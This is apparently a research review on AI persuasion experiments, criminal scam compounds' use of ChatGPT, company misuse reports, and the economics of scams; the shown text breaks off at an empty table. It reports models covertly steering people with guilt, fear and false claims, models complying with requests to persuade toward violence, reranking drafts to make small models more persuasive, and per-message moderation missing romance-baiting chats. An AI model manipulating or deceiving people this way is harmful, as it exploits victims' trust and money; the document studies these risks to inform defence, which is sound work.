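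## Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Tests of AI in live, scam-like conversations have been small, with 22 people in the week-long chats and 240 in the phone calls. Research on persuasion in general is much larger. Thousands of people have talked to chatbots about politics, investments or charity, so researchers can detect effects of a few percentage points. But participants have little at stake, because most of these studies measure only changes of opinion, and those that involve money involve only a few pounds or dollars.

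### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 online workers, with one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the US, the UK and India). Participants judged a policy proposal, split an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, heard one side of the case, and then rated it again.

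A control group read the case on flip cards. Everyone else had a text conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a side to argue for and didn't reveal this. One version of its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The other gave it the covert goal without those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

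Participants then made choices that seemed to involve real money. They could donate part of a bonus, about three dollars, to a campaign group, invest an extra dollar in the mix of funds they had chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among people who at first preferred the other fund, 153 switched and 282 didn't with the flip cards, for odds of 0.54. With the AI told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 didn't, for odds of 1.87. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio makes the effect look larger than the percentages do, since the share who switched less than doubled,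 from 35% to 65%.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a covert goal (odds ratio) | AI told to manipulate (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: invested the extra dollar | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
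| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The AI changed what people thought much more than what they did with money. The small rises in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. The rise in investing is too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. People invested in whatever mix they had settled on, so someone who ignored the AI's advice and still invested counted as a success. Investing was also a reasonable bet, because the dollar could double but lose at most half its value. The AI may simply have made people more confident about investing.

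Finance has the highest odds ratios partly because the flip cards used as the baseline were weak there. Among people who already leaned towards the recommended option, the cards clearly strengthened that preference for 17% in finance and 58% in health, where they were written as reviews by other users. The AI told to manipulate did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health. It was therefore at least as effective in health, but its advantage over the cards was much smaller.

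On health, the AI with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. It strengthened the preference of 50% of people who already leaned its way, compared with 58% for the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety restrictions on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

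Another LLM searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was only given a covert goal. Yet the two versions changed about as many minds and raised the same share of donations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did.

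These correlations don't show that fear puts people off, since the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. The LLM that counted tactics was also unreliable on borderline cases, where it matched human judges only 57% of the time. The version told to manipulate did better than the other version on some measures in finance and health, where nobody counted tactics. Still, a safety test that only counts manipulative phrases would be a poor guide to how many people a model can sway.

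Results in India differed from those in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Most of the other research on AI persuasion comes from the US and the UK, so its findings may not apply well to victims elsewhere.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which compared possible sources of persuasive power. The experiments collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in a control group (say, at 60 instead of 50), not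 that 10% of people changed sides.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

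A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than the training it gets after pretraining. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Small, free models can also become much more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the biggest commercial models therefore can't keep this skill from criminals. The harder part for a criminal may be getting the training data, though a large scam operation that kept its chats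 and knew which ones ended in payment would have similar data.

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

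Instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instructions cut the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13 but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same AI with and without personal information and found that the information had a small effect, 0.4 points. This is a better test of personalisation than an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, whose result seems to conflict with it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that 900 people took part in the earlier experiment, and that the odds of persuasion were 81% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for a human without any. That comparison can't show what personalisation adds, because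 it changes both the persuader and the information.

Personal details may also serve a different purpose in a scam. They help the sender of a phishing email pass for someone the target has reason to trust, whereas in a political argument they only help to choose the right point to make. The small effect here therefore doesn't contradict the larger one for spear phishing.

Opinions about candidates move less. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots seemed to work best on people who opposed the candidate they were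 arguing for. Opinions shifted even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### AI against paid human persuaders

An AI that outperforms a flip card or a control group may be no more persuasive than the person a criminal might otherwise employ. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders in a quiz where each question had two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of the answers, which was right or wrong at random. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success.

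| Answer the persuader argued for | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong | 46% | 35% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The 46% includes people who would have got the question wrong on their own, but so does the figure for human persuaders, so this doesn't explain the 10-point gap. This test is one of the closest to a scam, because the persuader was trying to mislead people who stood to lose money. But the quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful and could use their own knowledge. Claude's influence also faded over the ten questions, while the humans' didn't, so an AI's early lead might not last through a scam that takes weeks.

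Claude's opponents in the quiz were ordinary online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI against much stronger persuaders. These were professional canvassers, elite debaters (including four world champions), and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

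| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had an average effect of about 13 points. No human reliably beat that average. Debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after coaching, even though they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

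The speed and length of the AI's replies explain most of its lead. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This limits what a scammer could gain, because an AI posing as a human on a messaging app would give itself away if it sent 300 words within a second. But most scammers aren't world-class debaters, so for a scammer who now employs ordinary people, the random online workers are the more relevant comparison. The slowed-down AI still had roughly twice their effect, although the two groups took part in different rounds.

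Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated with as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This fading matters much more for elections than for fraud. A fake bank employee needs the target to stay convinced only until the end of the call, and a romance scammer can renew the effect every day.

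### From opinions to actions

A scammer needs people to act, and a change of opinion poorly predicts whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

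Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signatures. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the two may still be moderately related. But other results in the study also suggest that what changes opinions most is different from what gets the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan the next step, was the best way to get signatures, at 23.7 points.

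The AI's strength in factual argument may therefore matter less for scams than the debating results suggest. But every technique worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points, so a scammer wouldn't need to find the ideal one. The researchers suspect that getting people to talk to the AI at all is the bigger obstacle.

The AI mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, scams often work on people who already want what is offered, such as a job or an investment. The AI may be better at getting such people to act than at persuading people who have no interest in the offer.

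The contest with human experts also included a test with real money. After a chat with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

The AI's lead of about 15 pence per person came mostly from larger gifts. The AI got 6 more people in every 100 to give something, but even if each of them had given the full pound, that would account for only 6 of the 15 pence. If the same happened in scams, AI would increase the loss per victim more than the number of victims.

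*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers wanted to promote a fifth of the books. Of those using the search engine, 22.4% picked a promoted book, about what chance would produce, compared with 61.2% of those using the chatbot. Labelling the promoted books as sponsored made no significant difference. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people noticed it.

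Steering people toward a particular book is far easier than getting them to hand over their savings, because they already intended to choose a book. The result is most relevant to scams people encounter while already shopping or looking for investments, especially if they see the chatbot as a neutral assistant. It is less relevant to an unexpected call from a stranger.

### How persuasion has changed with newer models

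AI has overtaken human persuaders within a few years. A 2023 review cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that early systems were no more persuasive than humans on average. Chen and colleagues saw a similar change when comparing AI with political adverts. An earlier experiment had found no clear difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign videos. In August 2025, four newer models raised the share of people supporting lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect at 22 points, and xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest at 19.

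The format may explain part of that gap, since the video lasted at most a minute and the chat was interactive. But the earlier experiment also compared a chatbot with campaign adverts in a similar setting, so improved models are a likely reason for the change.

AI's effect on opinions has grown less dramatically. In the 2025 experiments with UK adults, the best version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points. The newer models that faced the debaters averaged about 13 points, on issues the debaters had picked because they expected to be persuasive on them. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they don't suggest a large increase. The second study ended in May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

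In Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the average odds of changing someone's belief were roughly double those for Gemini 2.5, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). The test had too few participants to rule out chance. Google said it had seen no evidence that the newer model was more effective, while Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is more likely than chance. They are probably right that there was an increase, but the error bars are so wide that it could be very small.

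### Whether models refuse to persuade

A persuasive model is of little use to a criminal if it refuses to help. Kowal and colleagues instructed models to persuade people in favour of clearly harmful acts, such as physical violence and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied in fewer than 10% of cases, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied in almost all of them. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to 25% with a setting that makes it reason for longer. In tests from August 2025, even the model with the lowest rate had complied in about a quarter of cases, so OpenAI and Anthropic had made progress.

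The models would probably resist being used for fraud less well than these refusals suggest, because the test's instructions named the harm outright. A scammer can ask for something that looks innocent, such as a friendly chat that ends with an app recommendation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in the week-long chats. None of the models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment refused to argue for a political position. A criminal can also switch to another model when one refuses.

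### Do these results apply to scams?

The argument for applying these results to scams is that scammers and honest persuaders use many of the same skills. Both have to answer objections, find out what the other person cares about and ask for something at the right moment. Scammers already do much of this by text, and AI has raised more money than professional canvassers in text conversations. In the donation test, people rated the AI as more empathetic and better informed than the canvassers. AI also did better in the week-long chats, where more people installed its app than the human's.

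The first argument against applying these results to scams is that opinions in a survey are easy to change. A participant who moves a slider from 50 to 63 loses nothing and may never act on the new opinion. Even the donations came out of a £1 bonus that people had only just received. Giving 20 pence of that to a famous charity is not a mistake, and it is little evidence of whether the same person would send $5,000 to a stranger. In DeepMind's experiments, the AI's effect was already much smaller when people could donate or buy something than when they only gave an opinion.

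Participants were also paid to take part, earning about £12 an hour in the contest with human experts. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Like the volunteers in the week-long chats and the phone calls, these participants started partway through the scam process, at a stage most real targets never reach.

A request for a large payment may also trigger suspicion that a political chat doesn't. People have heard warnings about scams, banks ask questions, and relatives step in. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could overcome such obstacles. The closest evidence comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as biased. However, suspecting a chatbot of political bias is very different from suspecting a theft.

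*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of its experiments, describes them as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also cautions that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution is the better guide to interpreting the results. These studies are good evidence that AI can handle the conversation in a scam at least as well as most people a criminal could hire, but they give no usable estimate of how many more victims would pay if scammers used AI.

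The results probably apply best to fake investments. Those scams involve long text conversations with people who already hope to make money, and a stream of plausible figures would help convince them. The results apply least to a text about an unpaid parcel fee or a call from a supposed sheriff's deputy, where the scammer relies on haste or fear and makes hardly any argument.

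## What is known of criminals' own use of AI

Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the week-long chats with volunteers, interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Romance-baiting is one of the long investment scams to which the persuasion experiments probably apply best. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work.

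### Inside a scam compound

The gangs work from compounds, some purpose-built and others converted from casinos or apartment blocks. Managers threaten workers with violence if they miss their quotas, and charge them inflated prices that keep them in debt. A scam goes through three stages:

1. First contact: workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating profiles. They have to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience within a few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue.
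2. Trust-building: workers chat with the target for weeks or months under an invented identity. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask for details.
3. Extraction: senior staff take over and move the victim onto a fake trading platform, where they use the same small payouts and growing demands as job scammers.

In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extracting money from victims, management, money laundering and technology. Researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data that the division's personnel department confirmed.

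Gressel and colleagues describe 87% of scam labour in general as suitable for automation, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one division. The share of staff who could be replaced is also a poor guide to how much more a gang could earn. Even if AI took over all 260 or so of those jobs and got three times as many victims to trust the scammer, the gang would still need enough senior people to take the victims' money. Fewer than 40 people in this division did that work.

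### What workers use ChatGPT for

Most of the 34 used ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, and to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. They also pasted in victims' messages and asked for replies. Thirty of them connected through software that hides a user's location, and managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

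Gangs also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that the invented person was real. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious uses of AI, such as having an LLM vary the opening messages or help one worker chat with several victims at once.

Using AI to translate messages and handle several chats at once mainly lets a gang approach more people, while using it to write better messages could raise the success rate. One gang's AI specialist said that LLMs made the gang's scripts more convincing, but the interviews include no figures on how many more victims paid.

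The gain from ChatGPT also depends on what workers had before. They already had weeks of training and scripts to copy and paste, which senior staff kept refining. ChatGPT might improve those scripts much less than it would improve a new worker's own writing.

### Why people still did most of the chatting

None of the insiders reported a scam in which AI handled all of the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. They said the main reason was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. Gangs also left extracting the money to their most skilled people, because one mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. A victim who has doubts about a large deposit needs an immediate, convincing answer, and somebody has to manage the fake platform at the same time.

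The cost barrier may already be weaker. The interviews ended in 2025, and over the previous year the researchers had seen gangs automate more of the first contact and early chats. An LLM also needs no dormitory or guards, and a police raid on a compound wouldn't stop it. Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable. A gang that already holds hundreds of captive workers has less reason to switch than a new one without a compound, so the change may begin with groups that these interviews didn't cover.

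The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and included only people who were physically safe and mentally stable. The sample wasn't random, and several of the 34 may have worked in the same compound. The fact that all 34 used ChatGPT is therefore weaker evidence about other insiders than the same result from a random sample, which would suggest that at least nine in ten used it. Most low-level workers also know much more about their own tasks than about the gang's earnings.

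Recruiting trafficking survivors through a charity is an especially poor way to find full automation, because a gang that had replaced its chat workers with AI would leave few survivors to refer. The absence of reports of full automation is therefore good evidence about compounds that still use forced labour, but weak evidence about other scammers.

### What AI companies have detected

AI companies can read what scammers type into their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian border town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and make images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some also used it to run the compound, for example to record workers' debts and fines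 or to advertise "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals.

ChatGPT therefore helped with extraction too, at least by producing fake documents and screens. Criminals could also get these without AI. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

| Stage | What criminals used AI for | What they could use instead |
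|---|---|---|
| First contact | Varied opening messages, material for dating profiles | Fixed scripts |
| Trust-building | Translation, polishing, replies, face-swapped video calls | Scripts, workers who speak the language, a human stand-in on video |
| Extraction | Images of trading screens and official documents | Ready-made copies of trading websites |

Other company reports describe similar uses. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI for tasks including scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe whose operators wrote in poor English and asked Claude to make it sound native. A later Anthropic report (2025) describes a romance scam bot that ran on AI models.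 According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), criminals typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several models in one operation.

These reports and the interviews have different blind spots, so their agreement makes each more credible. Together they establish that organised scammers routinely use LLMs, mainly to write and translate.

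OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) doesn't establish that ChatGPT made the Poipet network's scams more effective. It says only that the messages "might be more engaging" than those in traditional scams, and OpenAI had no similar scams without ChatGPT to compare them with. OpenAI estimates from the network's own messages that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. They mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and the total losses are unknown.

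In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic tries to assess uplift, which it defines as how much more harm criminals caused with AI than they would have without it. It judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, none of which measures how often the operation succeeds. The most automated phishing case in the report involved a group whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. AI registered the web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins, while a person mainly adjusted the instructions.

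That group targeted more than 20 organisations, and in one campaign it took email records from at least eight. The 20 include organisations that the group had only researched or planned to attack, and nobody has published how many people received an email, so the success rate of its phishing can't be calculated from these figures.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Scammers who run open models on their own computers don't appear in these reports, and some who use commercial models probably escape notice because friendly conversation looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues had an LLM write 250 week-long romance-baiting chats that stopped before any request for money, then ran them through three companies' moderation tools.

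| Tool | Flagged tax scams | Flagged romance-baiting chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 18.8% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0% | 1.6% |

Even the few flags on romance-baiting chats were mistakes. OpenAI's tool, for example, flagged a friendly joke as harassment. These tools check one message at a time, but a company's investigators can look at a whole account or follow tips from others. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. Still, the number of scams AI companies report can't show how often scammers use AI.

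### Where Microsoft's 450% comes from

Microsoft appears to offer data that the other companies' reports lack on how often people click on AI-written phishing emails. A security blog post by Microsoft (2026) refers to a "450% increase in click-through rates" from AI and concludes that criminals are using AI to make phishing more effective as well as more frequent. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* gives corresponding figures from Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025, in which people clicked on 54% of AI-written phishing emails and 12% of conventional ones.

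Those figures match Heiding and colleagues' small experiment with university volunteers, so they almost certainly don't come from attacks on Microsoft's customers. The 450% figure probably comes from the same comparison, since 54 is 4.5 times 12, but that is an increase of only 350%.

The summary of the 2026 Digital Defense Report by Microsoft (2026) makes a more modest claim, that phishing and impersonation "remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization". This fits the interviews better, but it could be true even if the success rate has not changed.

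### Do scammers who buy AI tools earn more?

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so analysts can sometimes see both what a scam earns and what its operators buy. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), presented to a US Senate committee, includes an analysis by Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments. The analysis compares scams that visibly paid sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and LLMs, with scams that didn't.

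| | Paid AI vendors | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes the higher number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes the bigger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* similarly concludes that these operations get money from a larger share of the people they reach.

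Payment records can't show whether operations with AI links deceive a larger share of the people they approach, because the records include only people who paid. These operations could receive nine times as many transfers by approaching nine times as many people with the same success rate, or by getting more payments from each victim. They also don't seem to get more money per transfer. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 with an AI link and $133 without, but this comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages.

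Bigger operations also buy more of everything, which could explain the whole gap in income between buyers and non-buyers of AI tools, even if the tools had no effect. Suppose 10 large operations earn $5 million each and 90 small ones earn $300,000 each. If six of the large ones and nine of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers earn $2.2 million on average and the rest about $520,000, roughly a fourfold difference even though the tools didn't change anyone's income.

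Other figures in the same testimony suggest that the size of an operation matters a great deal. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Probably only large operations need so many accounts, so the accounts themselves are unlikely to have multiplied a scammer's income by 238.

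The comparison could also hide a real benefit from AI, because the group with no visible payment includes AI users too. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI tools in ordinary ways. If all of the 34 insiders' gangs used ChatGPT, the comparison may largely be between scammers who bought specialist tools with cryptocurrency and scammers who used AI from elsewhere. Following the same operations before and after their first purchase would help control for the difference in size, but gangs may buy tools because they are already growing.

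### The video call at Arup

Individual cases help show which steps of a fraud needed AI. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to criminals. According to Hong Kong police, the employee at first suspected that a message about a secret transaction was phishing, but stopped doubting it after a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

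The criminals could hardly have imitated several familiar people on that video call without AI, though they didn't need it for the first message or the transfers. The employee was already suspicious, so without the call the scam might well have failed instead of causing a very large loss.

Criminals have long used well-timed emails alone to trick companies into paying them, and only 0.5% of the complaints to the FBI about this kind of fraud in 2025 mentioned AI. The Arup case shows that a deepfake call can overcome an employee's doubts. How often such calls succeed is unknown, because companies have little reason to disclose the ones that employees recognised as fake.

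### The Binance theft

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) describe the steps of the attack, based on Binance's investigation.

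| Date | What the hackers did | Did it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an employee to download a tampered software tool, which an advert had placed above the real one in search results | No |
| September | Posed as recruiters, interviewed an engineer who was looking for a job, and sent a test assignment that contained malicious code | No, though AI could have helped |
| 20 October | Used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more developers' computers | They used AI, but it was Binance's |
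| 29 October | Used one developer's computer and another's stolen credentials to move the money | No |

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI the hackers could use. Segal says the hackers' other methods were all traditional: "None of it required a model". Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so a story about deepfake interviewers would have better served its commercial interests.

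Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, lists "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict Segal, since Teng may have meant the internal tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets.

Segal is probably right that the theft didn't need AI, because fake job interviews were already a well-known hacking technique. But AI may still make a step cheaper or more likely to work, even if people can do it without AI. An LLM could have written the recruiter's messages or helped to invent the company, though it is unclear from the published account whether one did. AI was certainly used in the step of taking over computers, but that isn't evidence that it made anyone easier to deceive.

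The lure was effective largely because downloading and running unfamiliar code is a normal part of interviewing for a programming job. Segal points out that an employee who later becomes suspicious also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the problem means admitting to a job search. Segal recommends running such code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. This would stop the attack whether or not AI had helped write the messages.

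Labeling a theft AI-enabled can also change the statistics. The Binance theft was seven times as large as the total losses in the FBI's 2025 complaints that mentioned AI, so anyone who counts it as AI-enabled because of the internal tool could report an enormous rise in AI crime from a single theft.

Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each threat counts as one attempt, one success in 58 would be a rate of 1.7%, but a "threat" could be anything from one suspicious email to a campaign of several months. Binance hasn't published how many of the 57 involved deception or AI.

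## Economic models of scams when deception becomes cheaper

Scammers spend much of their time on people who will never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models which targets are worth that time. In this model, cheaper conversations can lead to more victims even if AI is no more persuasive than a human scammer. The model also helps show which defences would still work.

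### Herley's model

Suppose a scammer can reach *N* people, and a share *d* of them are "viable", meaning that they will pay if pursued and the scammer will be able to keep the money. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain of *G*. Pursuing anyone else wastes time and effort worth *C*. The scammer can't see who is viable but can make guesses, and so pursues a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the others. The expected profit is:

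*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

If the scammer pursues everyone, *t* and *f* both equal 1, and the scam makes money only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, for example, each victim has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failed pursuit. An individual is worth pursuing if their chance of being viable is above the same threshold.

Herley used the model to explain why emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, a country many people associate with scams. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Herley argues that the implausible story saves the scammer work, because most people dismiss the email and the few who answer are unusually likely to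 pay. A more believable story would attract more victims, but also many more doubters, who would take up hours of the scammer's time before backing out.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story might be common because newcomers copy a low-effort format that used to work. The objection is fair, but the calculation of when pursuing a target is profitable doesn't depend on Herley's explanation of the emails.

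### When it pays to pursue everyone

Suppose a scammer can reach a million people, of whom one in 1,000 is viable (*d* = 0.001), and each victim brings in $2,000 (*G*). If each failed pursuit costs $20 (*C*), pursuing everyone would bring in $2 million and waste almost $20 million. To break even, the scammer must be about ten times as likely to pursue a viable person as a non-viable one, because *t* / *f* must be at least (1 − *d*) / *d* × *C* / *G*, which is 999 × 0.01. If the cost falls to $0.20, the required ratio falls to about 0.1, so pursuing everyone is profitable. The break-even cost for pursuing everyone is about $2 per failed pursuit.

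How many people become victims also depends on how well the scammer can pick targets. One of the scammers in Herley's examples, when comparing a random viable person with a random non-viable one, can tell which is which 90% of the time. With that level of skill, the example gives these results:

| Cost of a failed pursuit | Whom the scammer pursues | Victims | Others pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
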